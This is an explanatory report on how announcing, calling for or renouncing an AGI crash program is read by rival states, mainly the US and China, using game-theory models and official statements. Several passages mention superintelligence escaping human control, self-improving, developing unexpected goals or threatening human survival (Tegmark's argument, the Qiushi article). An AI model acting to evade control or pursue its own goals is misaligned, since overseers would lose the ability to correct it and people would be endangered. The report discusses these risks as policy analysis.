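# How Announcing or Forswearing an AGI Crash Program Is Read by Rival States

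## What is an AGI crash program, and why does it matter what states say about one?

An AGI crash program is a state-run or state-directed effort, open or secret, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as fast as possible. AGI means AI that matches human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence (ASI) means AI that vastly exceeds it. A crash program is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since late 2024, some Americans have urged the US government to run a similar program for AGI, mainly because they fear China will build it first. Others want states to promise publicly not to run one.

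Such statements matter because rivals have to act on incomplete information. Chinese and American planners cannot see into all of each other's laboratories and budgets, so they rely partly on what the other side says. Planners who conclude that the other side has started a crash program may speed up work at home or look for ways to sabotage the program. The threat of such sabotage is central to a 2025 deterrence proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Planners who hear a promise to abstain have to decide whether to relax.

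### Calls, announcements, denials and renunciations

A *call* is a demand for a crash program from someone who has no power to order one, such as an advisory commission, a think tank or a campaigner, so it commits nobody. An *announcement* is a government's declaration that it is running a crash program or is about to. A *denial* is a government's claim that it is not running one now. A *renunciation* is a government's public promise not to run one.

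Denials and renunciations differ in what could prove them wrong. Inspectors with enough access could in principle check a denial on the day a government makes it. A renunciation concerns future conduct, so a rival can only keep watching. A denial that was true when made can also become outdated if the government later starts a program.

Officials' statements do not always fit one of these categories. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", a remark that Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites as one sign of how far nuclear analogies have shaped American policy talk. Because Wright held high office, the remark was more than a call for a program, but it did not launch one. A foreign analyst would have had to guess whether it was a slogan or a hint at a real program.

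### The American calls

The best-known call for an AGI crash program is the opening recommendation of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission (USCC) in 2000 to advise it on the economic relationship with China and what that means for national security. In November 2024, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system used to determine which orders American suppliers must fill first. The program would have run largely through private firms.

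The commissioners described AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, and added that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Matching people is AGI in the ordinary sense, but beating the best of them at everything comes close to superintelligence. A rival would be far more alarmed to hear that Washington should race for the second. The Washington Times (2024) printed an even harsher version of the line, with "usurp" where the commission's executive summary has "surpass".

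All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but it holds 32 recommendations, so the vote does not show how strongly each member felt about this one. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, defended the recommendation at a hearing, saying that if the Chinese government reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". According to ThePrint, which also notes the commission's reputation for hawkish proposals, commissioner Jacob Helberg suggested faster permits for data centers as one way for government and industry to work together. A week earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had asked for more government funding of AI, which is not the same as asking for a crash program.

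Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, opposed the recommendation within a day, calling the race to AGI a "suicide race". In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) argued that a system better than people at thinking in general would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself faster than anyone could follow. Nobody yet knows how to control such a system, he reasoned, so even the winner of the race would lose. Tegmark also accused the commissioners of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. That accusation is exaggerated, because the recommendation doesn't address control. His complaint that the commission had heard from too few AI experts is stronger. The commissioners took testimony from 59 witnesses that year, but only one of their six hearings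 dealt with emerging technology.

The commission cannot spend money or direct an agency, and Congress may ignore its advice. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, attributed the recommendation to Congress, though the article correctly attributed it to the commission. Anyone in Beijing who read only the headline would have mistaken the recommendation for policy. The commission then moved on to other priorities. Its next list of recommendations, which The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* covered in November 2025, put a single federal body for economic statecraft first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's staff research paper *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the commission's definition of AGI.

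The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, made a more detailed proposal in January 2025. Its memo to the incoming president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, asked for several "moonshot" programs at once, arguing that AGI is not purely a matter of hardware and so a country can afford more than one attempt. One program would follow the model of Operation Warp Speed, the federal push for Covid-19 vaccines, and put a large computing cluster on a military base under a general officer. The think tank also wanted the National Security Council to draw up options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other states had turned against the United States. A reader in another capital would find both the race and the plan for attacking competitors' systems in the same six-page memo.

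In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) supported a large national program but proposed the Apollo moon program as its model instead of the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimated that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was classified, military and aimed at a single weapon, whereas Apollo was public and civilian and spread its benefits widely. Chessen and Martell warned that the Manhattan framing "could spark exactly the kind of militarized race" that Washington wants to avoid, and they wanted the program to include careful diplomacy with China from the start.

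Chessen and Martell offer no evidence about how Chinese officials would take the gentler label, and parts of their case suggest it might not reassure them. They support American "global AI dominance", list defense among the program's uses, and praise Apollo for guidance and propulsion techniques that also served the military. A suspicious reader could believe everything they say about openness and still see the program as a bid for the lead. Even without goodwill, though, openness still lets outsiders see more of what the program is doing.

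### Official steps up to December 2026

The nearest thing to an official American announcement of an AGI crash program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that other officials also compared it to the Apollo program. The order is narrower than either comparison suggests. It directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform on which scientists can train models and run AI agents for work in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and it does not use the term AGI.

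The funding also suggests that Genesis is not an AGI crash program. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 Genesis projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). That averages about $18 million a project, and the total is around a twentieth of what Chessen and Martell estimate one year at Manhattan or Apollo scale would cost. A state rushing to build one thing does not usually split its money among 278 projects. Genesis is a state program that the government describes as urgent, but its stated goal is faster science.

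On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the order defines the new term as whatever US law already defines as AI, and that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress. The official term therefore covers even a spam filter, and its use does not imply a machine far beyond human ability. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) summarizes some experts' view of the term as "more aspirational than accurate".

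A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* names its four leaders: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and the head of the federal personnel office. Their job is to coordinate federal policy and deal with companies and the public. Trump did not give them a system to build, but the name sounds like a military unit and two of the four come from intelligence and defense.

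None of these steps is a crash program in the sense defined above, since none directs anyone to build AGI or superintelligence. That judgment is based on what the government has published, which would reveal little about a secret program. The government's website on the policy, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, makes the distinction harder to see from abroad. It opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and presents Genesis as fifteen agencies working with industry and universities to solve problems "using super intelligence", which, read literally, implies that the United States already has it.

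The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, counted at least two Chinese national programs that openly aim to reach AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It noted that the United States had no program with AGI in its name. Both Chinese programs are research institutes, and the think tank describes their work as basic research, talent training, and the search for safe and controllable AGI through cognitive science and neuroscience. This shows an ambition to reach AGI, but it does not show that the state has ordered them to reach it as fast as possible, which a crash program would require.

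### The security dilemma, cheap talk and costly signals

Kuiken made a defensive case for a program, arguing that the United States must hurry because China might reach AGI first. The same argument, with the countries reversed, supports a Chinese program equally well. Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. This can happen even when neither state wants a fight, because each knows its own motives but sees only the other's preparations, and preparations for defense can look much like preparations for attack.

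In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from the belief, held by many supporters of a race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, Chinese planners who thought the United States was close to building it would have to choose between permanent subordination and attacking American data centers and chip plants, perhaps by cyberattack. They call the two countries' position a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to. Chessen and Martell reject the premise. They think AGI will be a general-purpose technology and that the idea of a "wonder weapon" is mistakenly carried over from the atomic bomb. How a rival reads a statement about a crash program depends on which of these views its leaders hold.

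If fear of the other side drives the race, an honest statement that a state isn't racing should help, but a state that is secretly racing can say the same thing. Such statements are *cheap talk*, meaning that a liar can make them as easily as an honest speaker can. A used-car dealer, for example, can say that a car runs perfectly whether or not it does. Cheap talk is not always false, and people rightly believe it when the speaker has no motive to lie, but a state that is secretly racing has a strong motive to deny it.

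Now suppose the dealer offers to pay for all repairs in the coming year, and that buyers will pay $1,000 more for a car with this warranty. A sound car needs perhaps $100 of repairs and the wreck needs $2,000, so the honest dealer gains $900 by making the offer while the dishonest one loses $1,000. The warranty is a *costly signal*, an act that a deceitful party would find too expensive or risky to imitate. Such a signal works only if the act is sufficiently more expensive or risky for a liar than for an honest party. A fancy showroom costs both dealers the same, so the buyer can't use it to tell them apart.

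A state with a hidden AGI crash program can renounce such programs as easily as a state without one, so a renunciation alone gives rivals little evidence. To be credible, it would have to come with something that hurts a state with a hidden program much more than a state without one.

### Why AGI programs are hard to read

In the United States, companies do most of the work on advanced AI. Gibbons points out that the heads of a few firms decide which powerful models to release, whereas the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. So the United States could accurately deny having a government program while the country as a whole moves as fast as it can. American analysts blur the line between government and private projects. Katzke and Futerman list Stargate, a privately funded data center venture with promises of $100 billion to $500 billion, among the signs that the United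 States was heading toward an ASI project, because Trump announced his support for it the day after taking office. Even the low figure is some twenty times the Genesis commitments. In September 2026, Trump posted a document with "Era of Super Intelligence" in its title, signed by him and six technology leaders, including the heads of Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. A Chinese official, used to a system in which the Party can direct companies, might not distinguish between firms that are partners of the state and firms that are its instruments.

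There is also no agreed test for when AGI has been achieved, whereas the Manhattan Project could test whether its bomb exploded. The USCC requires AGI to surpass the best human minds, the Special Competitive Studies Project speaks of "levels" and expected the next one within the year, and Trump's order makes "super intelligence" a synonym for AI in federal agencies' official language. A state could renounce AGI and keep building systems that it sincerely describes as falling just short, while its rival sincerely calls the same systems AGI and accuses it of cheating.

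Finally, civilian and military work can share computers. The Genesis platform is for scientists, but the order also requires it to meet security standards that fit a national security mission, and the platform brings together universities, companies, weapons-related laboratories and "national security sites". From outside, a data center looks much the same whether it is used for drug design or for something more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman grant that ordinary AI is hard to sort into civilian and military, but they expect an ASI project to stand out by its scale of computing and power and by the movements of researchers. Their argument weakens as commercial data centers grow toward the size a crash program would need, since scale then no longer distinguishes a state's project from a company's. Official openness could make up for some of this, but the recent American direction is not encouraging.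 After the Pentagon's AI office took on the "super intelligence" name, experts were urging it to publish more about its work, as its predecessor had done, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

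## How could a public call for a crash program make a rival race harder?

A public call for a crash program doesn't commit a country to one, but it can change what a rival government expects that country to do. This matters only if the rival's best choice depends on its expectations. In the game theory model called a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so expectations don't affect its choice. In a *trust dilemma*, each side would rather hold back and races only because it fears that the other will.

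### Why racing might be a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence did bring a decisive military advantage, a state that raced to build it would face three dangers. First, its rival might attack. Second, its builders might lose control of the system, which would be a disaster if it could defeat the armies of great powers. The sudden leap in ability that such an advantage requires would leave little time to learn how to control it. Third, even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country, which would make a coup easier. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a state that raced alone to end up worse off than if nobody had raced.

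In their account, whether a state should hold back depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build themselves. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad as losing control of their own. So they build. If they put the Chinese chance at 5 percent, holding back would be safer, even though the technology would be the same.

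The textbook version of this situation is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather have half a stag than a hare, but a hunter who suspects the other will chase a hare does better to do the same.

Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race, though only the relative sizes of the numbers matter. Their printed table seems to swap the payoffs for the outcomes in which just one state races. Read in the usual way, with the row player's number first, it gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a state that races alone. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did (10 against 0, or 2 against 1), but in their text a state should race if its rival does, and mutual racing is stable. Swapping the two numbers makes the table fit the text. The payoffs then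 have the same order as in the stag hunt in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which gives 0 to a player who cooperates alone and 2 to one who defects alone.

With the swap, a state's own payoffs look like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

It is stable for both states to hold back or for both to race, because in either case neither would gain by changing course alone. Both prefer that neither races, but each needs some confidence that the other will hold back too.

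### How much confidence holding back requires

Let *p* be the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back yields 10 if the rival also holds back and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 10*p* on average. Racing yields 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival races, so it is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* must exceed 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, a state could think its rival is probably racing and still do better by holding back. Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that inspections would not have to be anywhere near perfect for an agreement to survive.

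That result depends on how much better mutual restraint is than the alternatives. Leaders may value mutual restraint less if they doubt that superintelligence would escape control, or if they regret giving up the medicines and economic growth it would bring. If mutual restraint is worth only 3 points to them, holding back is the better choice when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* must exceed 1/2.

The payoff for holding back alone matters as much, and *The Manhattan Trap* seems to set it too high. A state that holds back alone gets only one point less than a state in a mutual race, although it faces a rival with a decisive military advantage, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a worst case. They can reply that a mutual race might end in war or extinction, which is no better, but leaders who think they would probably survive a race won't accept this. If holding back alone is worth −10 points to them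 instead of 0, the condition becomes 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 1 + *p*, and *p* must exceed 11/19, or about 58 percent. Even leaders who agree that a race would be terrible would then need a good deal of trust before they stayed out of it.

### What a call does to that confidence

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose planners in Beijing think the United States will hold back with probability 0.6. They also think a prominent American body would publicly call for a crash program with probability 0.5 if the country is heading for a race, and 0.2 if it is not. Then they hear such a call.

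Out of 100 imagined cases, the United States holds back in 60 and races in 40. A public call for a crash program comes in 12 of the 60 cases where it holds back and in 20 of the 40 where it races. The United States therefore holds back in 12 of the 32 cases with a call, so a call should lower the planners' confidence that it will hold back from 0.6 to 12/32, or 0.375.

If the planners value mutual restraint at 10 points, they still hold back, because they now see a 0.375 chance that the other side will hold back, well above the 1/9 they need. If they value it at 3 points, they need a chance above 0.5, so they race. Before the call, holding back was worth 1.8 points to them and racing 1.6. Afterwards, holding back is worth 1.125 and racing 1.375. The call changed their choice only by making them less sure that the other side will hold back, and they learned nothing from it about American laboratories.

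The size of the drop depends on how much more likely a country heading for a race is to make such a call than a country that isn't. If American advisers called for crash programs in all circumstances, a call would provide almost no evidence. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 and 0.2, confidence would fall only from 0.6 to 0.57. An analyst in Beijing who knows the USCC's reputation might therefore give little weight to its 2024 recommendation.

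Repeated calls lower confidence further only if each is separate evidence. After a second independent call, confidence would fall to about 0.19, and after a third to about 0.09, which is too low even for planners who value mutual restraint at 10 points. Twenty news stories about one recommendation are one piece of evidence, so planners who counted each story separately would be more alarmed than the evidence justifies.

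A public call could even mildly reassure a rival. A government with a secret program has little reason to want an advisory body asking for one in public, so the request suggests that no program exists yet. But it also makes a program next year more likely, which probably matters more to planners deciding on investments that take years to pay off.

Because a call is public, it also affects what each government thinks the other is thinking. Planners in Beijing might dismiss the call but still worry that Washington expects them to be alarmed and will speed up as a precaution. Baliga and Sjöström model a similar situation in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. Two decision-makers, each unsure about the other, choose between a hawkish and a dovish action, and an outsider with an extreme agenda sends a message that both can hear. The result depends on whether the actions are *strategic complements*,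 meaning that each player finds hawkishness more attractive as the other becomes more likely to choose it. If they are, a hawkish outsider can make both players more aggressive and leave both worse off, through what the paper calls a "fear-spiral".

In a trust dilemma, racing is worthwhile only when the other side races. A hawkish outsider's message, such as a public call for a crash program, can alarm the players into racing even though it is cheap talk. A dovish outsider's message cannot change their decisions in the same kind of game. These results apply to the model's idealized players, and real officials may be easier or harder to frighten.

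### If racing always pays

None of this applies if racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Root (2026), of the American research institute RAND, models the United States and China this way in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his simplest version, the two countries interact once, and both would see the most economic growth if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root also adds "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI, repeated interactions and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Prospects for cooperation improve only when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

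In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a call for a crash program would not change a rival's choice, because the rival would race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this game to depict the view it opposes. Each side gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*. Racing is worth more for every possible *p*, so the rival would race even if it fully trusted the other side to hold back.

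They then revise the payoffs in three steps. They cut the value of a mutual race from 2 points to 1 because it risks catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. They add that a company or state in the lead might struggle to keep rivals from stealing its models. At this point they consider racing no longer dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. It does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so the slightest doubt about the rival favors racing. Only the third step, which raises mutual restraint from 3 points to 5 for the benefits of cooperation, produces a trust dilemma. Holding back is then the better choice when 5*p* > 1 + 2*p*, or *p* > 1/3. Planners whose confidence had fallen to 0.375 would therefore narrowly favor holding back, and one more independent call would tip them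 toward racing.

The table compares the payoffs so far, in the order mutual restraint, racing alone, mutual racing, holding back alone.

| Situation | Payoffs | Confidence needed | Before the call (0.6) | After the call (0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint is worth a great deal | 10, 2, 1, 0 | above 1/9 | hold back | hold back |
| Mutual restraint is worth a good deal | 5, 3, 1, 0 | above 1/3 | hold back | hold back |
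| Mutual restraint is worth a little | 3, 2, 1, 0 | above 1/2 | hold back | race |
| Holding back alone is a disaster | 10, 2, 1, −10 | above 11/19 | hold back | race |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 4, 2, 0 | no level is enough | race | race |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of their payoffs, not the size. The order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, but the effect of a public call also depends on the sizes, and nobody has measured how leaders in Beijing or Washington value these outcomes.

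*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also from RAND, presents a model that can produce either game and shows where the disagreement lies. Each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives up some safety work. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and wins a prize worth *A*, while the other gets a smaller prize, *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still reaches AGI first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

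A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the extra chance of winning times the difference between the prizes. If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, as in a trust dilemma.

The payoffs also imply how confident a country must be in its rival's restraint before holding back is the better choice. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival holding back, *g* the gain from speed, and *c* the shared danger. If the rival holds back, accelerating gains *g* but creates the danger, so holding back is better by *c* − *g*. If the rival accelerates, the danger exists anyway, and holding back loses *g*. Holding back is therefore better when *p*(*c* − *g*) > (1 − *p*)*g*, which simplifies to *p*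 > *g*/*c*. A threshold of 1/9, as in the corrected payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*, would mean that leaders think the danger is nine times as large as the gain. If the gain exceeds the danger, holding back is worse at any level of confidence.

A call can also do harm by changing what the rival thinks AGI is worth. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the first prize is 100, the second prize is 20, the danger is 48 and the slower country has a 0.2 chance of winning. The gain from speed is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so Chinese planners will hold back only if they put the chance of American restraint above 24/48, or 0.5. Now suppose they hear how powerful the USCC expects AGI to be and raise their estimate of the first prize to 130. The gain from speed becomes 33, and the confidence needed rises to about 0.69. Planners who had put the chance of American restraint at 0.6 would start to race, even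 if the call did not change that estimate. The debate that follows a call could also have the opposite effect. Critics of the USCC's recommendation immediately talked about losing control of AGI, and planners who took them seriously would raise their estimate of the danger.

A call can also make AGI seem closer, which can weaken restraint. In a longer version of their game, Abraham and colleagues let countries invest round after round, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. If steady development earns more along the way than acceleration does, it can hold two countries back even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose accelerating alone would be worth 14 points more than holding back in the round when AGI arrives, while steady development earns 2 points more in every other round. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each round, the gain from accelerating, weighted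 by the odds, is 14 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.7 points. That is less than 2, so restraint holds. If the chance is 20 percent, the gain is 3.5 points and restraint fails. It is far from clear, though, that steady development earns more along the way, since companies usually hope to profit by releasing products sooner.

In every version of Abraham and colleagues' game, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. They did not set out to study messages, though, and they assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks and rewards in the same way, so a call could not tell either one anything new. They list both assumptions among the model's limits.

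A crash program could make China give up the race, as some advocates may hope, if the race were a game of chicken, in which each side would rather back down if the other is sure not to. Hawkish actions would then be what Baliga and Sjöström call *strategic substitutes*, and a hawkish outsider could not stir up conflict. But Abraham and colleagues find that their model becomes a game of chicken only under conditions they consider unrealistic. One is that the country that holds back would have to be more likely than the other to reach AGI first.

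### Could a faster race be a safer one?

A call that speeds up a rival might do some good if speed made war less likely. Contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about whether it would. In her chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments are guessing at each other's abilities, intentions and limits. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. In her view, faster progress that both sides could see would shorten this period, and AGI itself might then help leaders forecast how a rival would react to a given step.

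Kreps's argument depends on both sides being able to see progress toward AGI. She assumes that governments can follow it through published test results, how much computing developers use and what companies disclose about their models. She wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first. A program modelled on the Manhattan Project would speed up progress but hide it. The open, Apollo-style program that Chessen and Martell proposed would suit her argument better. Kreps also concedes that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses while its rival hides may lose ground, and she names China as a government that might prefer to hide.

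Accurate information about a rival does not always reduce the danger. On the corrected payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*, a state that knows its rival is racing should race as well. Kreps could accept that and still argue that two racing states are less likely to start a war by mistake if they understand each other. But Katzke and Futerman fear a deliberate attack by a state that correctly sees its rival is about to win. Which worry is right depends on what AGI turns out to be. If it mainly helps leaders forecast and plan, as Kreps expects, a clear view of the other side's progress should help, but if it brings a decisive military advantage, a clear view of the other side's lead would provoke an attack.

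Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here. The sooner it comes, the less there is to gain from shortening the uncertain period, and the less time governments have to agree on what to disclose. Brundage also thinks haste is dangerous in itself. He points out that companies sometimes held back finished models for many months, whereas they now report days to weeks of outside testing. He grants that some of that change comes from better-organized testing.

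### Do rivals race as hard as they can anyway?

Perhaps an American call would make no difference, because China is already going as fast as its chips, electricity and engineers allow. In terms of the earlier example, if planners start with 0.05 confidence in American restraint, a call would lower it to about 0.02. They would race in either case, even if they valued mutual restraint at 10 points.

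Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state's own racing makes its rival likelier to race, because it persuades the rival that mutual restraint is impossible. They argue that a rival is not certain to race, and they take no position on what a state should do if it were. In 2025 they saw little sign of a race to AGI. Governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and leading laboratories, and developers let anyone download many of the best models. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in Chinese rhetoric or investment that China was pursuing such a race. Washington has since launched the Genesis Mission, but that is not a crash program for AGI.

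Rendall and colleagues similarly concluded in October 2026 that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that this idea is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and they suspect that some technology companies exaggerate the Chinese threat because they profit from policies that favor speed. They add that even the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China.

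These two works give weaker support than two independent ones normally would. Two of the 2026 article's three authors also wrote the 2025 paper, and both works rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh. Both also describe what China says and does in public, as the 2026 article acknowledges, and a secret program would leave much of that unchanged. They make a good case that a Chinese race is not inevitable, but they do not show that American calls for a crash program have changed, or would change, what Beijing does.

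The objection also treats racing as all or nothing. A developer that cannot get more chips can still race harder by skipping safety tests, no longer publishing its research or trying to sabotage its competitors. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries can always go faster by moving resources away from reducing risk. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do, so even companies that already compete fiercely have room to race harder. But because those policies concern competitors' actions, they do not show that a speech or a commission's recommendation would be enough to make the companies do so.

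A state that acts on the belief that its rival will race anyway can also help make that belief true. If the United States began a crash program for this reason and China answered with its own, American officials would take the Chinese program as proof that they had been right. They would have no way to find out whether China would otherwise have held back.

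## How has China read American talk of an AGI crash program?

Chinese officials have said little in public about an American crash program, and their comments have been mild. The angry replies came from news sites and a retired newspaper editor, who were responding to talk of bombing Chinese data centers, not of building AGI quickly. There is no clear sign that either kind of talk has changed Chinese plans or budgets.

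How much weight a Chinese response deserves depends on who gave it. A foreign ministry spokesperson's answers are government policy. Articles in the Communist Party's theory journals come close to policy, since their editors print only what the leadership will tolerate under the Party's name, but the articles do not bind any ministry. Essays by researchers in state newspapers and remarks by professors, company heads and commentators are opinion. Censors limit what all of these people can say, so agreement among Chinese professors is weaker evidence than agreement among professors who could safely disagree.

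### The foreign ministry answers a change of name

Beijing's most direct official reply was about the term "super intelligence". American officials used it in place of "artificial intelligence" when they briefed reporters on September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in the United States. Asked about this the next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", as translated in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump's order renaming AI in federal documents came three days later, so the ministry was responding only to the wording used at the briefing.

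China says it respects the American choice of term, but Party journals still use the ordinary Chinese term for AI. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson called the advance of AI "an ongoing process" and suggested that the parties seek consensus "in light of how the process may evolve". That leaves Beijing free to adopt the American term later or object to it.

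Neither government wanted a quarrel that week. The Hong Kong China News Agency's *Chinese Foreign Ministry Respects the US Term "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reported the reply alongside two AI agreements from the summit: a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A spokesperson protecting those agreements would have been polite about almost any term. The reply therefore shows that Beijing had decided not to treat the name as a provocation, but not what Chinese intelligence analysts made of it. The US government's website, read literally, implies that the United States already has superintelligence. If Beijing had believed that, it probably would not have answered with a remark about terminology.

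Xi Jinping set out China's general position in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be one country's solo performance but a symphony of global cooperation. Chen Zhimin (2026), in *China's Three Paths to Leading Global AI Governance*, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily, quotes this line and Xi's call to oppose any country putting its own security above that of others. That call comes close to describing the security dilemma as one of the rival states sees it. But Xi named no country or program, and his complaint fits American controls on chip exports at least as well as a race to AGI.

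### What the Party's journals have printed

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published an unusually dark warning about AI. In *How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that AI might develop goals people don't expect and could even threaten human survival during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

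Jacques Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau cautions that some Chinese readers take the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", that the article does not call for slowing down, and that it may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The editors did stand by the passage, rerunning it in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), which appeared on *Qiushi*'s website on November 27, eight days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

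Qing Yuan's article objects to repeated rounds of export controls and to small clubs that bypass the United Nations. It was not a reply to American talk of a crash program, and it refers to the United States only as one of "individual countries". Qing Yuan blames the controls and clubs for falling trust between the great powers and for the lack of progress on controlling military AI and assessing risks jointly. The complaint is about being shut out rather than a fear of being overtaken. A companion piece on *Qiushi*'s website, *Building a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System Together* (2026), suggested a modest remedy, starting with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

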